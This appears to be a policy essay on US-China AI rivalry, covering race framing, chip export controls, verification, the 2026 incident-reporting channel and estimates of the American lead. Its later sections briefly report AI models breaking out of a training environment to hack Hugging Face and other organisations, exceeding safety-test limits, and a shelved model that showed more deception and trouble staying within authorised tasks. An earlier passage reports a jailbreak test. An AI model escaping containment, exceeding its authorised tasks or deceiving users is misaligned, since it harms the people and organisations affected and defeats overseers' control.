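Ding's history concerns how fast organisations adopt a technology, so rapid progress in the models does not refute it. But he allows that AI that helps build better AI might spread faster than electricity did. Hacking is probably the hardest case for his argument, because an intelligence agency can use a new model without reorganising an army around it. He sees "some validity" in Anthropic's fear that Beijing would get early access to such a model, since Chinese rules may oblige companies to report software flaws to the state.

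### What a lead is for

Anthropic largely agrees with the critics that a close race would discourage testing and regulation. It proposes that the United States build a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028, which it thinks the country could do by stopping chip smuggling, blocking Chinese use of data centres abroad, and preventing distillation (training one model on the outputs of another).

The mathematical model of a race supports part of this, because a leader that is further ahead can be more cautious and still win. Ding is not convinced that a large American lead would be safer, and he quotes the same model to support his view. But the passage he quotes is about the number of teams, not the size of the lead.

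A better objection is that American laboratories would still be racing each other even in Anthropic's favourable scenario, in which the few laboratories that lead the world in 2028 are all American. Anthropic expects the lead to give democracies "breathing room" to set rules, but a company can use an extra year to build a bigger model, and a politician can use the lead to argue that the rules endanger it. David Sacks has already made this argument about America's current lead. The critics' complaint about regulation therefore still stands, unless a longer lead would make such arguments less persuasive.

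Anthropic also wants Chinese laboratories further behind because they do less safety testing. It reports that only three of the thirteen leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety evaluation by 2025. In a US government test that used a common jailbreaking technique, a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models tested. These figures are a fair reason not to let such a laboratory set the pace, but they are also a reason to talk to it about testing.

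### Bargaining from strength

Bessent frames AI as a race and is also in charge of the talks. In New York he said that Beijing was willing to discuss AI "because we are ahead, so we have to stay ahead". Anthropic similarly thinks useful engagement is most likely when the American advantage is large.

Bessent's aims for the talks are narrow. Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) describes his interviews around the Beijing summit, in which he proposed a protocol on best practices to keep "non-state actors" from getting powerful models. He also wanted to put American practices and values into AI and spread them to the world. Such a protocol would hinder terrorists and criminals, but each government could continue its own programme as before.

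His position weakens the claim that race framing makes cooperation politically impossible. An official who has called China's progress the biggest risk can present talks as a sign of American confidence, whereas Sanders, who rejects the framing, was accused of helping Beijing. Tough language may make it politically possible for some politicians to pursue talks.

Bessent's account of cause and effect is less convincing. American and Chinese officials held their first government dialogue on AI in Geneva in May 2024. The United States was ahead then and still ahead in 2025, when the second round never reached the agenda. If the lead was there throughout, it can't by itself explain why the talks stopped and later resumed. The methods of keeping a lead may also make talks harder. Fudan University calls chips the most readily verifiable test of each side's sincerity in the AI dialogue. That view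 suits a Chinese institution, but Ding also thinks tighter chip controls will undermine cooperation. He adds that the controls might be justified anyway, and asks only that their supporters acknowledge the harm to cooperation.

### Checking promises

Hawks object that promises about software are hard to check, but the people who make this objection most carefully want a deal. Brundage and Werner (2025), in *America First Meets Safety First*, argue that the United States and China should compete and cooperate at once, and that each must be able to verify what the other has promised, probably by tracking the use of computing power. Training a model takes a building full of chips and a great deal of electricity, which is harder to conceal than the finished model, a file that anyone can copy and hide. They cite as a precedent the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, when American and Soviet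 scientists measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites.

Even the United States, which designs the chips, has had difficulty tracking them. US officials suspect Megaspeed, a company based in Singapore, of diverting advanced Nvidia chips to China. Tang (2026) explained in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* that Megaspeed also sells Chinese companies computing power from chips in Southeast Asian data centres. The older American rules covered the sale of chips but not their remote use. A rule issued on 16 November 2026 requires overseas data centres that serve Chinese companies to identify their end users. Any treaty that capped computing power would need similar records from both countries and a way to verify them.

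This is a serious obstacle to a pause or a cap on training. It does not affect the smaller steps that critics such as Xiao propose, because those need no inspections. Hawks may even end up building some of the equipment for verification. A bill by Senator Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, would require advanced chips to carry location tracking. The bill is meant to catch smugglers, but the tracking would also be useful to treaty inspectors.

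### Who profits from chip controls

Few of the companies in this argument are neutral. According to Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026), industry groups have lobbied hard against Cotton's bill and a related one by Ricketts, with Anthropic a notable exception. One group, whose members include Nvidia, AMD, OpenAI and Google, told congressional leaders that even the impression of growing government control over American technology would put off foreign customers. The Dutch government has objected to Ricketts's bill on behalf of ASML.

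Nvidia wants to recover the Chinese market, which it has mostly lost. China's share of its revenue has reportedly fallen from over 20% to around 5%, and H200 sales there made up less than 1% of its data centre revenue in the second quarter of 2026.

Anthropic sells models, not chips, and the measures it recommends would hold back Chinese competitors. Its proposals against distillation would directly protect its products. According to a separate analysis from Fudan University, Anthropic is building a safety narrative that strengthens its market position. Ding complains that many of the people best able to criticise the company's paper now work for Anthropic or hope to, which is harder to dismiss as Beijing's view.

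### The American camps

Americans disagree about whether to sell chips to China and whether to talk to it about AI safety, and answering one question does not settle the other.

Members of both parties want to deny China advanced chips. Ricketts wrote his bill, the MATCH Act, with the Republican Jim Risch and the Democrats Andy Kim and Chuck Schumer. It would direct the Commerce and State departments to persuade allied countries to restrict their chipmaking equipment as tightly as the United States does, and would extend American controls to those countries' firms if persuasion failed. The House Foreign Affairs Committee voted 42 to 0 to approve a version of Cotton's tracking bill. Schumer also frames AI as a race, and in September 2026 he accused Trump of "handing China the technology it needs to win the AI race".

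Jensen Huang, who led Nvidia until November 2026, argues that selling China less powerful chips protects American security because it discourages China from developing its own and keeps it dependent. *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang resigns amid investigation* (Revell, Kazin and Betz, 2026) reported that he resigned during an investigation into his relationship with an alleged Chinese spy. His argument had already shaped policy. By the time of the Beijing summit, the Commerce Department had reportedly approved about ten Chinese companies to buy up to 75,000 H200s each, or about 750,000 chips in total.

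The dependence argument works only if Chinese buyers are willing to rely on American chips. Nvidia had delivered none of the chips by late May, and Trump said the Chinese had held back because they wanted to develop their own. Anthropic cites an executive at a large Chinese cloud company who said that American chips would make a "huge" difference to China's AI and dismissed the idea that importing them would slow its push for self-sufficiency. If that executive is right, selling the chips would strengthen Chinese AI without making it dependent on the United States.

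Bessent's protocol is the modest option for talks. Senator Maria Cantwell and sixteen colleagues asked for much more in a letter to Trump on 23 September 2026, reproduced in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell & Colleagues Push Trump To Negotiate AI Guardrails With Xi Jinping*. They wanted a formal agreement covering how companies develop and test frontier models, human control over autonomous systems, and technological verification of whatever the two sides agreed. All seventeen were Democrats, and they also asked Trump to consider a mutual pause in developing advanced systems, according to IANS's *US senators seek AI safety pact with China* (2026). Even so, they wrote of protecting American "leadership in AI".

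By contrast, Trump had rejected the idea of limiting AI development at the United Nations that week. He considers it vital to American technological supremacy, according to Enikos' *Politico* (2026), a Greek summary of the American outlet's report. In May, however, he had said that he and Xi "talked about possibly working together for guardrails", so he seems to object more to limits than to talks.

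Several supporters of chip controls have also supported safety talks. The Biden administration imposed the controls and held the Geneva dialogue. Anthropic would tighten the controls and supports dialogue with Chinese AI experts. Bessent leads the talks and has pressed the government to blacklist Megaspeed. Washington can therefore pursue one policy without giving up the other, though Beijing may link them.

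### Rubio's place

On chips, Rubio appears closer to the deniers in accounts from November 2026 than in his public statements, though he stands close to them in both. Caputo and Curi (2026), in *Scoop*, an Axios report based on six unnamed sources, describe a White House meeting on 5 November at which Rubio, Bessent, Hegseth and Jamieson Greer argued for action against companies suspected of diverting chips. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick warned that this would start a trade war. Trump sided with Rubio's group, reportedly for the third time that year, but six days later no action had been taken. A companion report by Curi and Caputo (2026), in *Scoop*, says that Rubio had drafted a memo on the problems with Megaspeed and that Lutnick had received it.

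The Commerce Department denied that Bessent had confronted Lutnick. The sources also had a motive for their account, because the Megaspeed scandal was then at its height and Lutnick's colleagues had reason to show that they had been on the right side. Bessent's statement on television two days later is firmer evidence. *Trump's inner circle throws Howard Lutnick under the bus* (Mollman, 2026) reports that he said the State Department, which Rubio runs, was among those that had favoured blacklisting Megaspeed "for months". That makes blacklisting the department's position.

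Rubio still differs from the members of Congress who want to deny China the technology. He has publicly accepted the president's decision to sell China some chips, and he told Ricketts that controls on chipmaking equipment matter most at the high end. When Ricketts asked whether allies should have to follow the same standards as American companies, Rubio agreed, but he spoke of a "hope" of building a coalition through Pax Silica and said that companies everywhere want to sell to a market as large as China's. Ricketts then asked him to support the MATCH Act, which would compel allies to follow those standards if persuasion failed, but Rubio did not comment on the bill.

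Some Democrats hold Rubio responsible for the whole administration's record. Schumer urged senators to question him about a loophole that may have let China acquire hundreds of thousands of cutting-edge chips. But the Commerce Department administers export controls, and if the Axios reports are right, Rubio was among those who warned the department about chip diversion.

Rubio has left the lead on safety talks to Bessent. He told Risch in June that his main reason for keeping a channel open to Beijing was to prevent conflict. He hoped to manage "a period of strategic stability" while expecting some struggles to last for decades, and he did not mention AI in that answer. His general test for foreign policy, in the written statement he submitted that day, is that American leadership "should always be on behalf of American interests". Bessent's protocol could pass that test, and so could the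 senators' agreement if the United States could verify it, so the test gives a negotiator little basis for choosing between them.

Rubio's Senate record, his reported advice on Blackwell and his reported part in the Megaspeed dispute all suggest that he favoured stricter chip controls than the government was applying at the time. No comparable evidence has emerged that he differs from the administration on safety talks. In November he said guardrails should come up at the next summit, which went no further than what Trump had said in May.

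## What the events of 2025 and 2026 show

Race framing did not make cooperation between the United States and China impossible. The two governments resumed official talks on AI in 2026, when American officials were still promising to win the race, and in September they agreed to open a channel for reporting AI incidents. By mid-November neither had said which incidents the channel would cover.

### From Geneva to Shenzhen

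US and Chinese officials first met to discuss AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024. In Lima that November, Xi and President Joe Biden affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. This is probably the most specific joint statement the two governments have made about AI, and Biden made it while restricting China's access to chips. No second round of talks took place in 2025.

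Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to restart the dialogue but signed nothing on AI, as Stan (2026) pointed out in *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*. Trade negotiators on both sides now mainly coordinated the subject, according to a Reuters report cited by Fudan University, whereas the Geneva round had followed a diplomatic and scientific track. In July the consultant Paul Triolo expected the next meeting to deal with basic definitions, such as what counts as a frontier model, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September*.

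That meeting took place on 20 September at JPMorgan's headquarters in Manhattan. Bessent proposed to He Lifeng, a Chinese vice premier, that the two countries notify each other of AI incidents serious enough to count as national security events. Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, reported that Bessent presented this as a way to communicate, not as a treaty. Jamieson Greer, who also attended, said that export controls on chips and chipmaking equipment were not part of the talks.

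Two days later Trump rejected global control of AI at the United Nations. On the morning of 24 September, before meeting Xi at the White House, he wrote that he wanted to leave the subject "exactly where it is", that China agreed, and that "Our guardrail is the DOJ!" (the Department of Justice). Hours later Xi stood beside him and said that the two countries had a responsibility to keep AI "always under human control". Roytburg (2026) contrasts the two statements in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, but the governments' positions were closer than the statements suggested. Caputo and Curi reported that China's foreign ministry had just objected to American companies' calls to slow down and warned against "fear-mongering".

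The White House announced the results late the next night. The two countries would hold a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with another meeting by November, and open a channel for communicating about incidents. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) confirmed the dialogue and the channel. The governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

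The United States and China used different names for the technology in their accounts of the agreement. The White House said both sides would call it "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, according to Berkowitz (2026) in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. The Chinese text, which *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes beside the American one, calls it AI throughout. The omissions in both texts matter more than this difference. Berkowitz noted that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the AI incident channel or what each side would tell the other. Bessent had said that officials would discuss the protocols in Shenzhen, according to *US, China agree on AI incident channel* (2026). On 17 November, two days before the presidents met there, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds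 Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that nobody had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

In Shenzhen, on the sidelines of a meeting of Asia-Pacific leaders, Xi asked for closer coordination against AI's safety risks. Trump opposed global rules that he said could constrain the technology, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported an agreement, but China's official account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), doesn't mention one. AsiaOne's *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026), a Reuters report that found few concrete gains for Trump, doesn't mention one either. Rubio had said nine days earlier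 that there was nothing to announce, and that still seems fair.

### Why the talks came back

American officials spoke of winning the race both in 2025, when there were no AI talks, and in 2026, when there were. Trump posted "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" shortly before Xi's visit, according to the German Marshall Fund's *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety*. Since the rhetoric hardly changed, it can't explain why the talks stopped and started.

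Critics can still argue that race framing limits what the talks cover. According to Caputo and Curi, the administration cited the race with China when it rejected the industry's calls to slow down, which is good evidence that the framing affects policy. But Beijing rejected those calls too, so neither government would have agreed to a joint slowdown in September.

Hawks can cite Bessent's explanation that China agreed to negotiate because it was behind. But Asia Times reports that Chinese commentators say Washington asked for talks because it feared China was gaining the upper hand. Both explanations are useful at home because they let a government negotiate without appearing to concede anything.

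New AI capabilities explain more. In April 2026, a month before the Beijing summit, Anthropic released Mythos, which had unprecedented hacking abilities. Chow (2026) reports in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* that it heightened concern about AI at a high level in both countries. According to Fudan University, Bessent spoke at the time of "a step change in the power of one large language model". In July, a group of OpenAI models broke out of their training environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. Anthropic later found that its own models had compromised three other organisations that month. Google's Gemini and the Chinese company Moonshot's Kimi K3 also went beyond the limits of safety tests.

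The American proposal in September was for reporting exactly this sort of event, so both its content and its timing fit the capability explanation. The experts quoted in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) also named cybersecurity as a weakness the two countries share.

Trade may also explain the talks. The two governments agreed a trade truce in South Korea in October 2025, and the AI talks have since been attached to trade meetings. It seems likely that the truce brought officials together and that Mythos and the summer's incidents led them to discuss AI. Because all of this happened within about a year, nobody can say how much each contributed.

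Some people think each side uses the talks to compete with the other. Kuo Yu-jen, a Taiwanese political scientist, told Reuters that Xi's aim was to "keep dragging things out and keep talking". Jeannette Chu, a former American export control official in Beijing, told an audience in July that dialogue helps Washington see what China is doing and where it is vulnerable. Talks held for these reasons could continue for years without making any model safer. They might still be useful in an emergency, and Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue in *Before the first AI crisis* for making them a habit for that reason.

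The critics have better evidence outside the bilateral talks. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that 29 countries signed an agreement in July to establish China's World AI Cooperation Organization, and that Rubio's Pax Silica had 24 signatories by then. At the UN Security Council in September, Pakistan, a founding member of the Chinese-led body, warned that measures taken in the name of safety "must not become instruments of denial of technology". Roytburg reads this as a criticism of American chip controls. If so, the chip controls themselves have made some governments suspicious of safety proposals generally, and that suspicion would probably persist even if Americans described the policy differently.

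An experiment could separate the effects of race rhetoric from those of policy, but the closest one dates from 2018. Zhang and Dafoe (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence: American Attitudes and Trends*, showed Americans different messages about an AI arms race with China. A nationalist message did little to change their views, while a warning about the dangers of an arms race lowered support for spending more on military AI. This is weak evidence against the idea that race rhetoric turns people against cooperation. But the respondents were members of the public, and the questions were about military investment and working with China. There seems to be no published experiment on whether race framing changes support for particular AI safety rules, or on how it affects officials.

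### How long the lead is

On 3 December, Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) used benchmark scores to estimate how far open-weight models trailed the best closed models available to the public. Anyone can download an open-weight model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. The best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind. In October, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, had put the gap in cybersecurity at six to seven months.

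The two estimates measure different skills, so the difference between them does not mean that China caught up over the autumn. Both also leave out unreleased models. American companies have stronger models in private, so the true lead may be longer than either estimate.

The United States has a much larger advantage in resources. Tanner and colleagues report a UN scientific panel's finding that the country has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, against 15% for China. US private investment in AI is roughly 23 times China's, according to Stanford figures cited by Fudan University. A critic of chip controls can fairly ask why five times the computing power has produced a lead of only a few months. A hawk can answer that there would be no lead without the controls. Settling the dispute would require knowing how Chinese models would have developed with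 unlimited chips.

Factors other than chip restrictions both widen and narrow the gap. American companies would be far better funded than Chinese ones even without the restrictions. Chinese companies may have kept up partly by copying. In a 2026 memorandum, the White House accused actors based mainly in China of "industrial-scale campaigns" to distil American models. If distillation accounts for much of the catching up, tighter chip rules would address only part of the problem.

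### The chips China did not take

Trump's decision to allow H200 sales could have tested the opposite policy, but the licences came with conditions. Under rules issued in January 2026, the US government takes a share of the revenue and the chips must pass through the United States for testing. Fudan University says this raised fears in China of tampering and hidden back doors. By July an American trade official said very few H200s had reached China and Hong Kong, and in September Stan reported that Chinese customs was still blocking them.

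So few chips arrived that neither Jensen Huang's argument about dependence nor the hawks' objection to it got a real test.

China is using more of its own chips. Domestic designs made up over 41% of AI chip shipments in China in 2025, and DeepSeek's V4 model can run on Huawei chips. That figure measures the number of chips, not their computing power, so it probably overstates the role of Chinese designs, which are individually weaker than Nvidia's. Critics of the controls see the figure as proof that Washington gave Chinese chipmakers a protected market. They are partly right, but Beijing was backing its chipmakers years before the controls.

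Beijing's refusal of the chips counts against the view that China is racing towards superintelligence. A government that expected the next two years to be decisive would surely have taken them despite the conditions. Beijing seems instead to be accepting weaker models now in return for independence later. The refusal may also have been less of a sacrifice than it seems, because Chinese companies could rent the same kind of chip abroad.

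### Renting chips abroad

Washington moved to restrict such rentals in November 2026. The new rule makes overseas data centres identify their users and requires licences for advanced AI chips in those that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). It took effect on 19 November, the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. AsiaOne links the tightening to the scandal that brought down Huang, so the timing may reflect embarrassment in Washington more than new thinking about the race.

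Moonshot reportedly expects the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses this access entirely. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (Business Times, 2026) attributes the estimate to unnamed sources. To gauge roughly how this would affect the American lead, suppose each new Moonshot model comes out three months behind the best American one, and Moonshot then falls another month behind each month until its next release. With a release every six months, it would be three to nine months behind, or six on average. With one a year, it would be three to fifteen months behind, or nine on average.

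Moonshot's statement is the hawks' best evidence that controls can lengthen the lead, because Moonshot makes China's leading open-weight model. It also suggests that the small lead so far reflects a large loophole in the controls. But the statement is a forecast, and Moonshot has an interest in how people judge the rule. Losing access entirely is the worst case, and a Chinese rival with a better supply of chips could overtake Moonshot. The rule was two weeks old when Raschka made his estimate, too new to have affected it.

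China has vowed to retaliate against American curbs, and Xi made looser chip controls one of his main requests in September, but China has not left the talks. For now, the two governments are discussing AI incidents while the United States tries to slow China's AI industry. Hawks have long said that talks and controls could coexist, but the talks might have been more substantial without the controls.

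### Whether a lead buys caution

A longer lead helps safety only if the leader uses some of the extra time for precautions. The mathematical model of a race predicts that the leader will, and Anthropic's case for a longer lead depends on it. Two decisions by American companies in 2026 seem to provide conflicting evidence on whether leaders do this.

In 2023 Anthropic promised to pause work on more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind. In February 2026 it dropped the commitments to pause that did not depend on what other companies did. The organisers of a November statement calling it "not a safe AI company" cited this decision, according to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026). A critic would say that a company near the front of the race gave up a safety promise it was better placed than most to keep, while a hawk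 would say that its rivals were too close for it to stop alone.

OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, because the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. Critics say racing discourages such decisions. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) says the model showed more deception and trouble staying within authorised tasks. Days earlier, Sam Altman had told the Security Council that OpenAI had slowed its development before and would do so again.

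The lead over China was the same for both companies, so it can't explain why they acted differently. Each also had a close American competitor. The decisions are hard to compare, because Anthropic changed a promise about its future conduct and can still pause, while OpenAI withheld one product and released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. Nothing suggests that OpenAI stopped training stronger models in between. It also had commercial reasons to hold back a model that deceived its users, particularly after its models had hacked another company in July.

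Watching the same companies as the lead changed would be more informative, and the remote access rule may make that possible. If Chinese releases slow down and American companies then test their models for longer, hawks will have evidence that they now lack. If the companies instead keep to their old schedules, Anthropic's argument will look much weaker.

The American government has shown some caution even without a long lead over China. In June 2026 Trump signed an executive order under which developers can voluntarily give the government up to 30 days' access to a frontier model before release. Delaying a release for the full 30 days would use up about a third of a three-month lead. But Tanner and colleagues point out that the order never directly mentions testing. Fear of China was also a reason for caution that summer, when the administration pressed Anthropic to disable its Fable 5 and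 Mythos 5 models worldwide after a hacking incident linked to China, according to the Washington Examiner.
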